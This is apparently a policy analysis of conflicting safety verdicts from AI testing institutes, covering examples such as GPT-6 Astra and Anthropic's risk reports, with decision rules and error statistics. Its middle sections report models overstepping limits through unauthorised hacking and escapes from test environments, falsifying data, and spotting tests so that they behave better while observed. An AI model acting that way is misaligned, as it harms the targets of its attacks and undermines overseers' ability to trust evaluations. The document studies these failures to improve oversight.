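Drug and aircraft regulators can keep a product off the market until the company supplies the evidence they want. EMA's committee sent Eisai three lists of questions about lecanemab, and Eisai took more than three months to answer the first. UK AISI and CAISI can't delay a developer's launch. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose AI model, but a developer doesn't need a licence before releasing one in the EU. If AI testers copied the European drug procedure without the power to refuse approval, developers could ignore their reports, however careful they were.

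Drug regulators also begin with the same figures. The FDA and EMA could argue about how much half a point on a dementia scale mattered because both accepted the trial that measured it. AI institutes usually produce their own scores, so they may have to settle disputes about prompts and token budgets before discussing what the scores mean. They also test mainly for danger and do not measure a model's benefits, so their results cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

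The argument for letting patients decide doesn't carry over well to AI, because a person who takes the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab accepts most of the risk personally, while someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers endangers other people. Aviation is a closer match in this respect, since passengers and people on the ground can't judge the flight software themselves.

Finally, a drug stays much the same after approval. Eisai needs permission for significant changes to how it makes lecanemab, so a doctor can assume that a new vial contains essentially what the trial tested. But an AI developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its safeguards within days. An AI licence would therefore need a rule about which changes require a new review. Aviation already has such rules, yet Boeing strengthened MCAS without the FAA fully understanding the change.

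## Conflicting verdicts on the same AI model

No two national institutes seem to have publicly reached opposed safety verdicts on the same AI model. They have had few chances to disagree this way, because institutes mostly publish scores and decline to say whether a model is safe. When two institutes issue a joint assessment, as they did for Kimi K3, they agree on the wording before release. Institutes may also give their bluntest conclusions to developers or ministers in confidence. The lack of public conflict is therefore only weak evidence that the institutes agree.

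Developers and private evaluators publish verdicts more often, and some of theirs do conflict. Governments could easily end up disagreeing for the same reasons.

### How two testers can reach opposite verdicts

The simplest cause of conflicting verdicts is a difference in scores. Suppose that SQuAD2.0, the reading test in the Network's pilot, had measured something dangerous, and that any model scoring above 80 needed extra safeguards. The British institute (73.3) and the Singaporean one (77.5) would have passed Llama 3.1, while the American one (82.7) would not. Neither the British nor the American institute would have had reason to doubt its verdict based on its own error bars, because the British score was about 17 standard errors below the limit and the American score was nine above it.

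Testers can also agree on a score but have different threat models. An institute concerned only with criminal misuse would clear a model that refuses to help criminals, even though the model might break into a computer while doing an innocent task. Or testers may share a threat model but set different thresholds, as European regulators did when they accepted the same trial figures for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab but disagreed about whether its benefit justified the risk.

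Testers can also disagree because they place the burden of proof differently, which is easy to overlook. Suppose two institutes both accept a failure rate of up to 1%, and together they see one failure in 300 independent trials. One institute objects only if the evidence shows that the rate is above 1%. It doesn't, so that institute approves the model. Its partner approves only if the evidence shows that the rate is below 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.6%, so the partner refuses. Both have applied their own rules correctly. About 175 more trials without a failure would bring the bound below 1%, and the partner would then approve too.

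A tester's interests can affect any of these choices, including which risks it tests for in the first place.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has several times agreed with a developer's conclusion while disputing the argument for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a "low" risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was also "low", but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

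A government that records a low risk rating without the reason for it will find it harder to judge whether the next model will also be safe. If the current model is safe because it can't do much damage, the rating may not apply to a more capable successor. The next model is more likely to be safe if the current one is safe because the company trained it well.

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were fairly independent. But if most of them rely on Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment, a single blind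 spot would weaken several at once.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Someone with only the public version could reasonably have reached a more favourable verdict.

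In November the disagreement was about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond people's control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July. Both can be true, since an early warning should come before the risk is high. It is also hard to tell from test scores whether the models had crossed the threshold. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area are saturated, meaning models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative.

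METR had much more access for this work, but the public can't check most of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it, so publishing everything might not have settled the disagreement.

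Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, and a weakness in that argument is not by itself evidence that the risk was higher.

### The 2025 cross-tests

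OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often but made more mistakes.

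Which company's model did better on invented facts depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. A hospital might prefer the model that declines to answer, while someone looking for ideas might prefer the one that guesses. The exercise also showed that rivals can find faults in each other's products and publish them politely. But neither company was a disinterested judge, because each chose its own tests and knew that the other was about to publish too.

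### GPT-6 Astra

The nearest thing to a public conflict between an institute and another tester concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for Sol as 6.3%.

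These verdicts come from very different tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with another AI simulating the tools, and a monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. UK AISI simulated difficult hacking tests, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A model could easily behave better than its predecessor in everyday work and worse under this kind of pressure.

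Another of OpenAI's tests is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's result. It also checks whether a model working on difficult hacking tasks will attack a system outside its scope. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports attack rates of 55.4% for Sol and 0% for Astra. The post argues that OpenAI probably trained away particular failures without fixing their cause, and that the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

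That explanation is plausible, but the wording of the instructions could also matter. When UK AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If OpenAI's test made the limits clearer than UK AISI's did, that could explain part of the difference. The post also overstates its case by describing minor misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks as almost exactly as common in the two models, when OpenAI reports it in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

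Even UK AISI's own figures vary, and none of them is Astra's overall rate of misbehaviour. The summary of its findings in the system card gives 60 unauthorised attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, and only 2 in 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. The 29.2% in its later report probably comes from a different set of scenarios or a different way of counting.

Astra also often considered whether it was in a simulation, and UK AISI did not know how much this affected its actions. If the model attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the simulations overstate the danger. But UK AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before taking unauthorised action.

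A model can also look better than it is because it recognises a test. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not consider the low rates it found for Astra substantial evidence either way, although they seem to support OpenAI's verdict. It had only three days for testing, and Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. To allow for this in its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI left out cases where either model mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This helps, but Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, so the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that Astra didn't recognise the test.

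UK AISI and Anthropic have had a similar disagreement about Claude. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs during UK AISI's cyber testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had realised that they were being tested. Better training should also make the models safer in real use, but awareness of the test might not.

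In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tested a later version of Astra than UK AISI had, and for a different kind of behaviour. Its result therefore only appears to contradict UK AISI's finding. Of the models it covered, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. UK AISI also treats the two versions of Astra as separate models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which measures how well they can break into a simulated company network.

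| Tester | Version | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.063% (Sol: 0.135%) |
| Apollo Research | Near-final GPT-6 Astra | Falsified data in a simulated research task | 0.17% (Sol: 36%) |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in simulated hacking tests | 29.2% (Sol: 6.3%) |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheating on tasks in 25 scenarios | 0.8% |

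Running UK AISI's scenarios on GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether the newer version attacks less often. Running Gray Swan's scenarios on GPT-6 Astra would show whether the older version also rarely cheats. Without at least one of these tests, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the version and how much from the behaviour each tester measured.

### National interest

NIST has said that CAISI will advocate US interests in the Network, so other countries have reason to look closely at its reports on Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. It concluded that the model was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but behind the leading American ones.

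The published scores mostly support this. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on all three tests of hacking and software engineering. But it beat Opus 4 on three of the other five tests, and its score of 93.1% on one of the maths tests was the highest of all seven models. CAISI included these results even though they were less flattering to American companies. Anyone with access to the models can try to reproduce them.

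National interest is easier to see in the choice of what to test. CAISI tested whether the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points and found that it did about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. This is useful to anyone relying on the model for information, but another institute might not count it as a safety problem, and the test covers only one government's political line. CAISI also reported the model's low download numbers, which are at least as relevant to commercial competition as to risk.

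*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a red rating means that development or deployment should stop until the developer has reduced the risk. These ratings are closer to verdicts than anything CAISI or UK AISI normally publishes, though they don't bind any government. If the laboratory rated an American model yellow and CAISI published only scores for it, the results would be hard to compare, especially since China isn't in the Network and there is no shared protocol.

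Allies may come into conflict sooner. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. If the Commission found that the companies had controlled their models badly and CAISI defended the companies, Europeans could suspect CAISI of protecting American industry, and Americans could suspect the Commission of trying to hold it back. Neither suspicion would show who was right. However, the investigations might deal with how the companies run their tests rather than whether a particular model is safe.

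### Whether developers act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether anyone acts on outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and other outside testers, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and looked for public signs of a response. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding.

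Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a fix without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. The true rate of action is probably higher than the recorded one, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Governments did little better. Casper and colleagues found some effect on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

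Some developers respond publicly. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke through them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that one developer promised its own investigation after UK AISI disclosed the unauthorised actions during its tests. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 in October.

The response to UK AISI's findings on Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI included them in the system card, though they are in tension with its own conclusion that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and released the model with a new system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. That system might well catch the kind of attack UK AISI saw. But OpenAI says its experience of using Astra internally shaped these safeguards, and does not credit UK AISI, so the monitoring would probably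 not count as a response by the Belfer study's standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter document for the same launch, repeats the conclusion about Astra's alignment and does not mention UK AISI's findings.

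## Rules for deciding when testers disagree

OpenAI and UK AISI did not have to reconcile their conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra because neither had promised a joint verdict. Two institutes running a joint test might have to find out why they disagree, then decide what to do if they still disagree.

### Finding the cause

The cheapest checks should come first. Comparing version numbers takes an hour, while designing a new test can take weeks.

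1. Confirm that both institutes tested the same version, with the same settings, safeguards and token budget. If they didn't, both results may be correct.
2. Exchange logs. Each institute regrades the runs that most affected its partner's score, without seeing the original grades. Members of the Network already agree, according to UK AISI, that reports should allow others to replicate the results and the analysis.
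3. Rerun each other's protocol. If each protocol gives the same score at both institutes, the protocols explain the disagreement. If one institute gets higher scores with both, the cause is probably in how it runs the model.
4. Agree on a test that would settle the point, and write down beforehand which results would change each institute's verdict. For Astra, this could be UK AISI's scenarios with the limits worded as they were in OpenAI's test.
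5. Call in a third tester, preferably from a country with no stake in the developer, and don't reveal which institute reported which result.
6. Record what remains as a difference of judgement, and say what each institute would decide and why.

The last three steps draw on adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried this on a dispute in psychology and published a protocol for it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* People who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig suspected that some of them misunderstood the word "and". Kahneman thought they were judging how well Linda fitted the description. Mellers acted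 as arbiter and collected the data.

In their first experiment, people made the mistake even with a wording that Hertwig expected to prevent it. With that wording, the mistake disappeared when the researchers removed an unrelated filler question and came back when they added five. Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the findings differently, but they had learned that the result depended on filler questions, which neither had been arguing about. AI institutes could easily make a similar discovery, because their scores depend so much on instructions and software.

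Two of the protocol's rules would be especially useful to governments. First, the arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate, so an institute couldn't suppress a result that embarrassed a company from its own country. Second, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment, with agreed deadlines for everyone. Without these limits, the side that benefits from delay could keep asking for another test.

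Institutes shouldn't expect the process to bring either side round to the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 people who took part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent, though 27 would try the method again. People whose projects collapsed did not reply, so the true record is probably worse. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman admits that he agreed in advance to a fair test of his own theory and then rejected the result. Written predictions can't prevent testers from doing the same, but they let others see when it happens.

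An experiment on AI risk had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 among 22 people. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The median among the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

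Testing institutes would usually disagree about something narrower, such as whether a model can break into a particular network. Evidence about AI's abilities also mattered to both groups of forecasters. One of the most informative events they identified was an outside evaluator finding, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, the Institute expected the answer to one of the best questions of this kind to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

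Some disagreements will remain because testers read a rule differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three judge models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's written rules for its models. One judge flagged 48.1% of the answers, and the others flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Most conflicts came from different interpretations of the rules, such as whether deliberately giving partial information breaks a rule about being factual. Institutes would have the same trouble with a phrase like "meaningful help with a weapon". A third tester can only add another reading, so someone with the authority to define the phrase has to choose which reading applies.

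### How the voting rule changes the errors

Suppose three institutes have finished these checks and must decide whether to block a model. Each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. These rates are invented to illustrate how much the chance of a wrong decision depends on the decision rule.

If any one institute can block, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. All three clear a safe model 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so at least one wrongly blocks it the other 27.1% of the time.

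Under majority rule, a dangerous model gets through if at least two of the three institutes miss it, which has a 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% chance of happening. A safe model is blocked if at least two raise false alarms, which has a 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% chance.

If all three testers must agree to block a model, they miss 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of dangerous models but wrongly block only 0.1³ = 0.1% of safe ones.

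The IAEA's Board and Europe's medicines committee both use majority votes, but the best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous, letting any one institute block a release, instead of requiring a majority, would stop about 10 more of the dangerous models and wrongly block about 219 more of the safe ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That seems likely for help with biological weapons, and much less likely for a fault that the developer can repair after release.

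The rule also gives great weight to a single institute's flag, which is weak evidence if it is only a vote. With these error rates, 9.6% of dangerous models and 24.3% of safe ones will get exactly one flag. If a tenth of all models are dangerous, a model that one institute flags and two clear has only about a 4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before testing.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning parties can take or block an action: the party with the most extreme estimate decides for everyone. One remedy it proposes is for each party to assume that its own judgement will be decisive, and to weigh its evidence on that assumption. An institute with a veto would ask whether it would still object if its partners had found nothing.

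An AI tester can often offer evidence as well as a vote, however. If it has broken a model's safeguards, it can share the jailbreak, and its partners can quickly check whether it works. Suppose such checks removed four out of five false alarms and no true ones. Each institute's false-alarm rate would fall to 2%, and a rule that let any one of them block a release would stop only 5.9% of safe models and still miss 0.8% of dangerous ones. This is a strong reason to let one institute pause a release but require a partner to confirm the finding before the pause becomes a block.

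Testers also differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three judge models checked 300 solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts. Two judges each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while the third, GPT-5.2, flagged 46.4%. At least two judges flagged 29.5%, and all three flagged 22.0%. These figures imply that about 47% were flagged by at least one judge, barely more than GPT-5.2's 46.4%. If one judge's flag were enough to block, the strictest judge would in effect decide alone.

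### Blind spots that testers share

So far we have assumed that the institutes' errors are independent. Now suppose that in 10% of dangerous cases, none of their methods can reveal the danger, perhaps because the model recognises all their tests and behaves well during them. In the other 90%, the earlier rates still apply. If any one institute can block, the chance of a miss becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%.

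| Rule | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Dangerous models missed, with the shared blind spot | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institute decides alone | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| A majority must agree to block | 10.4% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 48.8% | 53.9% | 0.1% |

Adding institutes that use the same methods hardly helps. If any one of ten such institutes could block a model, they would still miss 10% of dangerous models and would wrongly block 65% of safe ones. Two institutes whose methods differ enough to make their errors independent would do better. Even if each missed 28% of dangerous models, together they would miss only 7.8%, and they would wrongly block 19% of safe ones.

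Researchers have measured this effect in panels of judge models. They use the average correlation between the judges' errors, *ρ*, to work out how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means they gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, so they gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Each model chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

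Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how strongly their errors were correlated. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own. Leading models and small open-weight ones shared far fewer errors, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A method therefore has to be accurate as well as different from the others.

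*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judge models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges when deciding how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority was right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the most popular answer among 100 people as the right one, and some questions were ambiguous, so part of the models' shared error may be reasonable disagreement with those people.

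A judge model may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. An institute should therefore avoid relying on a judge from the developer it is testing.

These correlations don't apply directly to institutes, whose human staff may notice what judge models miss. But institutes often share tools, as Singapore and South Korea did when they used the same judge model in their joint test. Partners could run a small common set of tests so that their scores are comparable, then spend the rest of their time on different approaches. One could attack the model with prompts, another could retrain a copy to remove its refusals, and a third could study how much the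 model helps human volunteers.

### Combining probabilities

Testers can also report how likely they think a danger is. Suppose one puts the chance at 1% and another at 10%. The simple average is 5.5%. Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. The two estimates correspond to odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so this method gives 1 to √(99 × 9), or about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%. If the threshold is 5%, the combined estimate exceeds it under the first method but not the second.

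In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) set out when each method is correct. Simple averaging works when one of two possibilities is true and nobody knows which, such as when the testers have assumed different kinds of attacker and each assumption is equally likely to be right. Averaging log odds works when both testers are interpreting the same evidence. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) agree about log odds but think simple averaging has only a procedural justification, not one based on evidence. A government might still choose simple averaging because it is easy to explain and gives each institute an equal say.

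If each tester has found independent evidence, partners should multiply the two odds and divide by the odds they both started from, rather than average the estimates. For example, one tester may put the danger at 1% after testing and the other at 10%. If both started at 0.5%, each has found worrying evidence, and the combined probability is about 18%, higher than either estimate. If both started at 10%, the first has found reassuring evidence and the second has learned nothing, so the combined probability is 1%. Testers who report probabilities should therefore also report their estimates from before the test.

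An average also hides how far apart the testers were. Estimates of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, the same as two estimates of 5.5%, but the institutes that gave 1% and 10% may have a factual dispute that another test could settle. In the forecasting experiment, the two groups' final median estimates were 20% and 0.12%. Their simple average is 10% and their log-odds average is 1.7%, neither of which is close to either group's median. Any pooled estimate should therefore appear alongside the original ones.

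### One verdict or several

The institutes could publish their conclusions in three ways:

| | One agreed verdict | Majority verdict with published dissent | Separate national verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because one holdout can delay it | Faster, if the vote has a fixed date | Fast for each country, but the last may come much later |
| Accountability | Weak, because each institute can blame the group | Good, if the institutes publish how each voted | Good, because each answers to its own government |
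| Pressure to conform | High | Moderate, because dissenters must oppose allies openly | Low, though a powerful ally can still apply pressure |
| Use to a country without an institute | Easy to follow, but hides any doubts | Gives an answer and the case against it | Hard to use, because the country must choose between verdicts |

Separate verdicts are the most realistic choice for now, because no treaty binds the Network's members to a majority decision. The verdicts would be much more useful to other countries if the institutes also published a joint account of their disagreement.

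When EU agencies disagree, EU law obliges them either to resolve the conflict or to publish a joint document on the disputed science and the uncertainties in the data, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). For example, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sharply lowered its limit for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, based on effects on the immune systems of mice. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, considers the limit inappropriate, partly because it doubts whether those effects matter for people. EMA also disagreed with EFSA, and the two agencies met in November 2022 to look for common ground.

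EFSA published such papers with both bodies, and COT, a British committee on toxic chemicals, later cited them in its own work on bisphenol A. This gave an authority outside the EU access to the arguments on each side as well as the competing conclusions. COT has toxicologists to weigh those arguments, but a country with no AI specialists would still need help weighing similar arguments about an AI system.

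If some details of its dissent are too dangerous to publish, an institute could publish an outline and share those details only with trusted partners, as ISED suggests for test results.

Separate verdicts have a serious weakness when the model is open-weight. If one country lets a developer publish the weights, people everywhere can copy them. This has the same effect as requiring all the countries to agree before blocking a model, the rule that misses 48.8% of dangerous models. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that parties in this position hold back from acting alone. An institute could follow this advice by leaving the decision to the group, and still publish its disagreement about the evidence.

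Outside evaluators have asked companies for similar openness. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks companies to let several independent organisations work inside them, with access like that of senior staff, and to allow and encourage these evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees. It also calls for public release of findings and evidence, and for protection against retaliation.

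Publishing differences would stop a company from quoting only its most favourable evaluator. But the letter allows redactions to protect critical intellectual property, and Anthropic might have used that exception to justify removing the evidence METR found most informative in October. The letter doesn't say who would settle an argument over redactions, or what should happen to a model while evaluators disagree. Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms, though all signed in a personal capacity.

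### The model during the dispute

Without an agreement on what happens in the meantime, the developer can simply release the model.

| Measure | When it makes sense | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | The possible harm is limited and the developer can correct it | Nobody has to |
| Delay | The possible harm is severe or the developer is about to publish the weights | The developer, or the European Commission for the EU market |
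| Limited release | The model is useful to a few vetted users, such as people repairing software | The developer, or the Commission within the EU |
| Stricter safeguards | The dispute is about misuse through the developer's own service | The developer, though the Commission could press for them by threatening to restrict the model |

UK AISI and CAISI can only ask for these measures. The White House has more influence, as its hold on British testing suggested. But its framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers disputes. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump on 9 September, urged the administration to release the text.

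The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that reasonable disagreement among experts about whether a project could lead to human extinction is enough reason to interrupt it. It says evaluators reverse the burden of proof by letting companies continue until someone demonstrates a danger. This argument is persuasive for extinction, where a mistake is permanent. But if every dispute stopped the work, each tester would have a veto, and a government could hold back a foreign competitor just by refusing to be convinced.

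A time limit would make that harder. One institute's objection could delay a release for, say, 30 days, and the delay would then lapse unless a partner had confirmed the finding. The clock should stop whenever the developer withholds access or supplies a faulty version, so that the developer can't simply wait out the objection. Drug reviews in Europe stop the clock in a similar way while a company answers questions.

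A developer can tighten safeguards on a closed model or withdraw access to it after release, although it can't take back what users have already learned. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, it can't recall the copies. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within four days of the planned release of its weights, too late to rerun each other's protocols and call in a third tester. For an open-weight model, Moonshot or any other developer would have to agree before testing began that the release might be delayed.
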